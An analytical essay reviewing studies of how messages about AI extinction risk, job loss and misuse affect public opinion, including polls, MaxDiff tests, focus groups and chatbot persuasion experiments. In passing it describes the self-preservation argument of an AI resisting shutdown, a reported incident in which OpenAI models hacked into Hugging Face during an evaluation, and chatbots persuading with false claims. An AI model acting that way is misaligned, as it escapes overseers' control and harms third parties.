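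Roniger explains these results with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article raises readers' fear by 1.5 points, and that among people who read the same article, each extra point of fear goes with 0.4 points more perceived risk. Then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points of the article's effect on perceived risk pass through fear. If the article also lowers credibility by 0.5 points, and each point of credibility goes with 0.3 points of perceived risk, that path subtracts 0.15 points, so the two paths together add 0.45. Roniger found this pattern for perceived risk, which fear raised and low credibility lowered. For regulation, an important path was the belief that regulation would work, which helps explain why the hopeful article did well.

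Any such analysis is weakest at showing that fear makes people think the risk is higher. Random assignment ensures that the article caused the extra fear, but nobody randomly assigned fear itself. A reader who finds the argument sound may conclude that the risk is high and become afraid as a result. People who were already anxious about technology would also report more fear and give higher estimates of the risk, whatever they read. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change how afraid people feel without changing what they know about AI.

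Barten raised a different objection. With only one article per tone, some other property of the articles could have caused the differences. An obvious candidate is that the hopeful article contained information the fearful one left out. Someone who learns that people are making progress on a danger has a good reason to rate it lower, whatever the article's tone. Using several articles for each tone, all giving the same facts, would address this problem.

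Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. It was her first study of the kind, and she had one summer to write it. Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the participants. Because the study had a control group, the rise in perceived risk is still better evidence than the Observatory's surveys that an article about AI catastrophe can change what people say. The evidence that fear caused the rise is much weaker.

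### Articles about the benefits or the risks

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 compared positive and negative news about AI. It involved about 3,000 US adults in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either the benefits of AI or its risks, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects. In the section on education, for example, the positive article said AI could personalise teaching, and the negative one said students might never learn to write.

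Participants then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a scale from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.4 points, while the risks article lowered it by 0.8. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.2 points and reduced trust in science. The benefits article did not reduce support for regulation.

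The article on risks dealt mainly with everyday harms, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an argument about extinction. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes headline experiments which suggest that people worry more about present harms. The measured effects of the articles may also be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. That left 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in the control group. If impatient people think differently about AI, the groups were no longer alike.

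A single sentence changes people's minds much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), 55% of people supported developing AI after reading that it brings many dangers and could end humanity, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Researchers can also skip the question before the reading and ask people only afterwards whether the text changed their view. In a pilot study in early 2025, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts, 25 people to each, and asked how the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Of the participants, 79% said their concern had increased, including 21% who said they were much more concerned. About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

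In AI Impacts' main round, only 20% of people raised their p(doom). The texts and outcomes differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the question. Someone who would have given the same answer before and after reading an alarming text can still say it made them more concerned, perhaps meaning that it was alarming or that they agree with it. Asking how a text affected someone also suggests that it should have, and 20 of Wilson's participants were friends and family who had listened to him talk about AI for months. Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, and he concluded that the public is highly persuadable. The study can't support that conclusion because it didn't measure anyone's opinion before the reading.

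One of the texts contained the self-preservation argument, which the AI Impacts polls left out. It also explained that AI systems take their goals literally. Its example was an AI that is designing a nuclear power plant and would resist being switched off, "not because it wants to live", but to finish the design. The other texts were a summary of expert opinion, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about people gradually handing control to AI systems.

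The story raised concern the most, by an average of 1.88 points on Wilson's scale, and the text on literal goals and self-preservation raised it the least, by 1.24. This order loosely matches the AI Impacts ranking, in that text about people losing control of events did better than text about machines with goals. But the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant. If all four had been equally effective, differences this large would still appear about 18% of the time. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size, which he takes to mean that the texts shifted people's concern moderately. But the statistic he used, Cohen's f, measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and it would be close to zero even if all four had alarmed everybody equally.

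In conversation, Wilson had found the self-preservation argument effective with sceptics who say that AI is just a machine and has no desires. This may not conflict with the pilot, because the argument answers a particular objection, and a reader who never had that objection gets little from it. An experiment could test this by first asking people why they aren't worried, then comparing the argument's effect on those who mention desires with its effect on everyone else.

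### From 7% to 34%

The Existential Risk Observatory has also tracked what people say before they see any article. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. It counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but doesn't count "technology". The Observatory gives its sample size as 300, although the April 2023 surveys had 350 people.

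| Date | Listed AI | Margin of error with 300 people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5 |

Of the four increases, only the one from 12% to 15% is small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The level is much less certain than the trend. In 2024 the Observatory got 19% in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. But Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimated 9% in Britain from a very similar question that summer. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously.

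The question measures awareness only loosely. When the Observatory published the December 2025 figure in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a reader objected that people may know all about the risk but think three other things more likely. Barten replied that people rarely have three other serious worries about extinction. The objection still seems fair, because nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic would fill the list. The question also classes people who have studied the misalignment argument and rejected it as unaware, and it counts anyone who writes "robots" after watching a film as aware.

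The series also doesn't show which argument, if any, caused the rise, because each round records whether AI came to mind but not why. Some people who answer "AI" may have read about misaligned goals, others may fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, and others may just have noticed how capable the systems have become. The Existential Risk Observatory guesses that the jump in 2026 came from faster progress in AI and from what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention around it. That is plausible, but progress, incidents, expert warnings and news coverage all increased together, and five surveys can't separate their effects. At least early on, knowing about the technology was not enough by itself. In April 2023, at least 80% of participants in every survey knew of ChatGPT, but only 12% of the whole sample listed AI.

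Asking everyone who listed AI how they expected it to cause extinction would show whether the misalignment argument was spreading or people were only naming AI more often. Interviewing the same people in each round would be more useful, because researchers could see what each person had read or watched before first listing AI.

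## Extinction compared with job loss, harm to children and misuse

Extinction competes for attention with other worries about AI, war and climate change, and some critics think it gets too much. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editors' statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American that year.

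*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction claim into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment in AI, and the second is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does now. The first step could be wrong because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second could be wrong because more investment needn't stop anyone from dealing with present harms. But technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a distraction.

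If the claim is right, people who hear about extinction should become less concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. A survey can test for this effect on individuals, though not for effects on funding or legislation.

### Headlines about extinction and worries about the present

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

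Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The three main measures were AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and the impact if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

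| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
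| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, we would expect three or four of the 69 results to be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, whereas the distraction claim predicts negative ones. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, did not recur in the third. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small enough to be chance. The third experiment was also large enough to show that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the ten-point scales.

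The two results for impact still differ by more than chance would usually produce, so something about the second experiment may have affected its result. Half of its participants were British, and each participant rated only one statement for each type of outcome, whereas participants in the third experiment rated all of them.

The headlines did raise concern about existential risk, but the evidence for this is limited. The main article reports the rise only for capability, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that their capability question might mix how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. People who gave higher ratings may therefore have thought catastrophe more likely, worse, or only more possible in principle. The rise also varied with the answer scale in the third experiment, where it was 6% of the range on the five-point scale but only 3% on the ten-point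 one.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present problems.

Ratings are a weak test of whether one risk distracts people from others, because a person can rate every risk highly. Time and money are limited, so spending more on one problem can mean spending less on another. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

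The experiments also can't settle whether institutions have neglected present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) complains, for example, that the schools of thought behind long-term risk narratives receive outsized resources. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments weigh against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislator with time for only one bill may have to choose between dangers that a survey respondent can worry about at the same time.

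### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of which messages would make people act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no wish to play down that danger. But their paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms, and they present the test as validation of that strategy.

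The team surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. There were 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which works like this:

1. The respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
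2. They pick the one that would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative, and the one least likely to.
3. They repeat this with new sets of four until they have answered 15 questions.
4. The researchers combine everyone's choices into a score for each message.

If someone picks message A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, they prefer A to the other three and prefer both B and C to D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. MaxDiff also prevents people from rating every message highly, since they can pick only one of the four as the best.

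The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. In this test, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked one as best 1,300 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be 800/3,500, or about 0.23. A message picked equally often as best and worst scores zero.

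Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so the theme seemed to work however the team worded it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as worst, and existential risk came last overall. It was last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme in every group.

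With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's average a lot. This happened to mental health, where one message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. Better messages might have improved the score for existential risk too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

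MaxDiff measures only relative preference. Suppose one respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, and another would never sign one. If they prefer the messages in the same order, they will make the same choices and get the same scores. The results therefore don't show how many people any message would persuade to act, or whether it changed what anyone believes about AI.

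People may take little political action on the risk they rank first. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Three explanations for last place

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for existential risk with three ideas from psychology. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death lead people to defend their self-esteem and their worldview, so they dismiss the message. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, came third. The children theme came second, although focus-group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Perhaps a child's death doesn't remind adults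 of their own, but that wouldn't explain the result for weapons.

Another possible explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and most people would guess far less. Someone with this bias will find it unrealistic that AI could improve itself and become uncontrollable within a few years. But the bias should also make people underestimate how many jobs AI will take, and the jobs theme came first. The bias could still play a part if people judge the threat to jobs by what they already see, but have to extrapolate to imagine extinction.

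The third explanation is personal relevance. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and almost everyone has had a job or been a child, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This explanation fits the overall ranking best, but it doesn't fit every detail. Respondents aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and non-parents ranked children second. These people may have been thinking of grandchildren or of society in general. In a Clearer Thinking survey described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

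A simpler explanation is that most people consider extinction unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate harms, and it makes sense to act on the more likely danger if both seem serious. Some respondents may also doubt that a petition could prevent extinction but think one could protect children from a chatbot.

The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their three explanations hold for AI. Each would be fairly easy to test. For example, researchers could write two versions of an extinction message, one that mentions people dying and one that mentions only a permanent loss of control, and see whether the second does better.

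The strategy that follows from the ranking is also untested. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to independent audits, safety testing and liability rules, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also recommends starting with current problems before moving on to future ones. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the pressure might produce only narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, people seemed to adopt the specific recommendation they had heard, so a campaign about jobs might produce only demands to protect jobs.

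### Sixteen concerns, in brief and at length

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). It recruited them through Positly, the service that AI Impacts had used. The three biggest concerns were all forms of misuse: misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth, followed by the concentration of power, autonomous weapons, and handing more and more control to AI systems. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field, came thirteenth.

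People were more concerned about superintelligence than its rank suggests. Its average rating was above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as was the average for every other problem except the possible suffering of AI systems. The gap between the top three problems and the bottom twelve is well established, but many of the middle ranks could easily change in a new sample.

The ranking fits the AI Impacts polls, in which both versions of the misuse argument raised p(doom) more than the misalignment argument did. But a scammer who imitates a child's voice to get money from a parent does not threaten humanity's survival. Of the three leading concerns, only authoritarian control comes close to an existential risk, if AI made such a regime permanent. The survey shows that people readily believe others will misuse AI, but not that they expect the misuse to end in catastrophe.

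Rankings also depend on how researchers describe each problem. In an earlier Seismic Foundation survey of five countries, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). In Clearer Thinking's survey, job loss ranked fourth and relationships with AI companions ranked fifteenth.

Clearer Thinking's data also provide some evidence against the distraction claim. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried more about superintelligence also tended to worry more about job loss. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which cites Hoes and Gilardi, makes the same point in its title. Part of the correlation may come from people who choose high numbers on any scale, but if one worry regularly replaced another, some of the correlations should have been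 negative.

The survey also included an experiment. Clearer Thinking randomly gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each problem, and gave the other 203 the same definition followed by a longer description with examples. Comparing the groups was useful for judging whether arguments matter, because both learned what the danger was but only the second read why it might arise.

The long description of superintelligence included the self-preservation argument, with the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible. The description of ceding control was much milder. It explained that algorithms already choose which advertisements and videos people see, and that people may end up making fewer and fewer decisions themselves.

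Participants who read the long descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail about the dangers of AI does not meaningfully increase concern. One explanation he considers is that people already had stable views, since 74% of participants said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. Another is that they were already too concerned for the descriptions to add much, although the median participant's average rating of 2.63 left plenty of room for concern to rise.

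The experiment was too small to support the general conclusion. Its result of 0.14 wasn't significant, so the margin of error is at least 0.14 and the true effect could be 0.28 or more. Hoes and Gilardi found an effect that large in their first experiment, which also used a five-point scale and had more than seven times as many participants. The two studies used different questions, but their results don't contradict each other.

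The average also covers all 16 concerns, and Travis M. does not give separate effects for superintelligence or ceding control. If the self-preservation argument had raised concern about superintelligence by 0.8 points and the other 15 descriptions had no effect, the overall average would have risen by only 0.05. People reading 16 descriptions in a row may also have skimmed some. The experiment therefore does not show whether the argument persuades people.

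It does make very large effects on general concern unlikely. In Wilson's pilot, 52% of those who read the analogy about an eight-year-old with a trillion-dollar company said they had become moderately or much more concerned. If half of Clearer Thinking's readers had moved up one step on each question, the difference between the groups would have been 0.5 points.

### Reassurance that AI is not conscious

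FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 Americans, but most of that research has little bearing on extinction. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, wanted ways to explain that AI can reproduce society's biases. It ran its three survey experiments, with 7,867 of the participants, between July 2022 and March 2023, so many people took part before ChatGPT appeared. None of the texts they read argued that AI might escape control or that people might use it to cause a catastrophe.

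One result is still relevant to loss of control. Two of the texts described the people who choose an AI system's data, design it, test it and interpret its results. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of these texts agreed less that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%. The questions were about AI as it was then, so readers may have learned more about existing systems without changing their minds about future ones.

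In the interviews and focus groups, some participants began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, but seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness. The FrameWorks Institute regards this as progress because it treats the existential fear as a misconception that keeps people from discussing bias. The focus groups included only 36 people and the interviews 100, and there was no comparison group.

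These participants were reassured for a poor reason, because the misalignment and self-preservation arguments don't depend on consciousness. Learning that no conscious machine exists removes one reason to worry, but it doesn't answer those arguments. Studies in which concern goes up may have the same weakness, since a reader who worries about a machine that wants to live may stop worrying after one sentence about consciousness.

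FrameWorks also gave the focus groups examples of biased AI in policing, health care and child welfare. The conversation moved away from AI as an existential threat and towards preventing harm. If this counts as distraction, examples of bias distracted people from extinction, which is the reverse of what critics describe. But people naturally talk about what a moderator has just shown them, and they may have been as worried about extinction afterwards as before.

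The same research found that many people believe the user is at fault when AI does harm, not the technology or the company that made it. This may partly explain why misuse ranks so high in surveys. It could also make misuse a weaker argument for regulating AI developers, because people who blame individual wrongdoers tend to underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

### How the last-placed message can still change beliefs

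Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the Seismic test seem to disagree about whether it is worth talking to the public about extinction because they measured different things. Imagine a woman who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will destroy many jobs in her country and a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction. A message about jobs raises her first estimate to 61%, and a message about extinction raises her second to 8%. When asked which message would be more likely to make her sign a petition, she picks the one about jobs, because she thinks job loss is far more likely.

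The extinction message changed one reader's estimate by three points and the jobs message by one, yet the extinction message would come last in a MaxDiff test of people like her. A survey experiment measures how far her beliefs moved, while her choice in a MaxDiff test depends on how likely and urgent each danger seems after she reads about it. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit this pattern.

A message can also rank first because nearly everyone already agrees with it, in which case it can change few minds. A person who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may still do nothing because they don't know what would help.

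A message that ranks last can still be useful to a campaign. If the best message persuaded 6% of readers to sign a petition and the worst persuaded 4%, the worst would still bring in 40,000 signatures for every million readers. Some of those signatures might come from people who would have ignored the message about jobs. To find out, researchers would have to show each person one message at random, ask what they believe and then offer them a real petition. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment included a petition for responsible AI development, so it could serve as a model for testing Seismic's 18 messages.

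## Real incidents compared with expert warnings

In the summer of 2026, Engagious, a research firm developing messages in favour of AI safety rules, tried to make extinction sound less far-fetched by quoting well-known experts and by describing something AI had already done. It concluded that the real incident worked and the experts' warnings did not.

### Two rounds of focus groups

Engagious held one round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The participants took dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show researchers how they react to each passage.

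The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

The August script replaced the three executives with a recent event. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its AI models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI at first treated this mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The incident therefore illustrates the misalignment argument rather than the misuse argument.

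Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

### What else changed between July and August

Engagious credits the incident, but it changed several other things at the same time:

- It removed the three executives, whose names may have put conservatives off.
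- It openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular *Star Trek* episodes.
- It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. This scored much better, and listeners who agreed with it may have been more receptive to what followed.

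It would be hard to describe the incident without evoking science fiction. A reporter for Fortune (2026) called Hugging Face's own report a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". News coverage is a less likely explanation for the change, since OpenAI had made its disclosure a week before the July groups met and most August participants still didn't know about it.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts, and it does not report the number of participants or their dial scores. Focus groups are small, so chance can strongly affect the results. If, to invent some numbers, 4 out of 10 conservatives found catastrophe plausible in July and 7 out of 10 did in August, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Participants also hear one another, so one horrified person can influence the rest.

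The firm was looking for pro-safety messages, which is another reason for caution. It also tested a "techno-optimistic" script for the other side and found the script's arguments weak, but it had little reason to make them as strong as possible.

A survey experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly showing people the warnings, the incident, both or neither, with the same wording about science fiction in every group. Another group could read the incident presented as a scenario that experts consider possible. If the true version persuaded people more, vividness could not be the reason, because both versions would be equally vivid.

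National polls can't show whether real incidents or expert warnings change more minds. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Both polls came after the incident and after prominent warnings from the industry, so either could have influenced the answers.

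### Why trust matters less for an incident

Engagious' result is what we would expect if the participants were reasoning sensibly. A listener might think there is a 20% chance that capable AI systems will sometimes do serious harm that nobody intended. How much a piece of evidence should change her estimate depends on how much more likely she would be to encounter it if the danger were real than if it were not. The probabilities in the table are invented.

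| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' warnings, if she distrusts executives | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Executives' warnings, if she trusts them | 90% | 20% | 53% |
| A confirmed incident | 50% | 5% | 71% |

In the top row, she suspects that executives would issue warnings even if the danger weren't real, perhaps because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4, or 27%. A listener who trusts executives can reasonably raise their estimate much more after the same warning. The incident's weight as evidence depends less on trust in executives' judgement, especially as both OpenAI and the company its models had attacked confirmed it.

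Distrust of this kind seems common. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Amodei as saying that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and that most think promises that AI will cure cancer are deceptive. Appeals to authority have done badly elsewhere too. Expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts polls, and sceptical forecasters have asked for demonstrations.

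The table covers unintended harm, though, not extinction. If the listener thinks the danger, if real, has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the incident raises her p(doom) from 2% to about 7%. The incident is weak evidence about whether such systems could defeat every attempt to stop them. Someone who already expected AI systems to misbehave should hardly change their estimate.

People can also draw different lessons from the same event. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying the breach proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. The August script presented the incident as a step towards catastrophe, and a script built around Delangue's lesson might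 have had a different effect.

### Support for rules among people who aren't worried

In July, participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Several of these appeal to people for reasons other than catastrophe. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get chips and use them against the United States, and people can object to a data centre near their home without having any view about machine goals.

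The Quinnipiac poll, which used a much more reliable method, supports this finding. It found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73% were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone who was concerned supported the standards, nearly half of the other 27% must have supported them too.

An incident could therefore make many more people believe in catastrophic risk without adding many supporters of regulation. In the focus groups, the remaining resistance to regulation was mostly about government. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

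### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide much stronger evidence about whether facts persuade people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024):

1. A participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and explains why.
2. An AI model condenses this into a short statement, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
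3. A chatbot that has received the participant's explanation and rating tries to talk them out of the belief.
4. The participant rates the statement again.

A comparison group talks to the chatbot about something else. In the original study, more than a quarter of people became uncertain about their theory after conversations that averaged less than eight and a half minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The effect was still there two months later.

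*Just the Facts*, a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, removed one ingredient at a time. Participants started at about 80 points.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 10.9 |
| | Chatbot informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| | Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
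| | No facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard | 14.6 |
| | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| | Unrelated topic | 1.4 |

When instructed not to use facts, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its opening message asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. This approach had little effect, which suggests that emotion was a poor substitute for evidence. But the instruction removed specific facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

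The other ingredients may still contribute something, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. For instance, a warning about persuasion might help people resist it slightly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection when they saw it before an AI tried to change their political views.

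The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations about British politics were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, which means the message had 66% to 71% of their effect, well within that range. A written argument about AI might be about a third less persuasive than a conversation, or weaker still if it isn't tailored to the reader.

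### Evidence, authority and false facts

In the conspiracy experiments, the source's prestige was evidently not essential to changing people's minds. People with little trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the comparison group. In another study, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI.

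But when Costello and colleagues analysed what the chatbot said, they found that belief fell more when it cited experts and credible sources, and also when it rebutted people's claims with facts. The difference between the two was small enough to be chance. This is only a correlation, but expert opinion may help when experts vouch for a particular fact and do little when people hear only that important people are worried.

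Facts can change people's minds, but so can questions about their reasons. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs by asking such questions. Facts don't always work. In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland study of a belief tied to party loyalty, personalised rebuttals left people about where they began. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics, most of them with an AI, and hardly changed their opinions.

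False facts can also be persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the chatbot had no safeguards and was allowed to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative, although over a quarter of the key claims in them were false.

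When the researchers told a chatbot to use only accurate claims, arguments for the conspiracy raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguments against it still lowered belief by 11 points. The truth has an advantage, but only if the speaker sticks to accurate claims, because listeners can't check every claim as they hear it. Even accurate claims misled some people when the chatbot chose them selectively. A message about AI could likewise mislead people with a true story about a real incident.

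Practice with a chatbot may not make people better at checking claims, either. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who discussed real and fake news items with a chatbot over a month. The conversations corrected participants' mistakes at the time, but by the end of the month participants did 15.3% worse on new items without the chatbot's help.

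### From the past to an uncertain future

Conspiracy theories are about things that have supposedly already happened, and most of those in the experiments were false. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a rod along its top edge held it out. No comparable fact can settle whether an AI system will escape human control in 2040. The evidence is indirect, and both sides can cite plenty of it accurately.

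Refuting a detailed conspiracy theory is also easier than establishing a forecast of catastrophe, because one wrong detail can discredit the theory, while the forecast needs support at every step from misaligned goals to human defeat.

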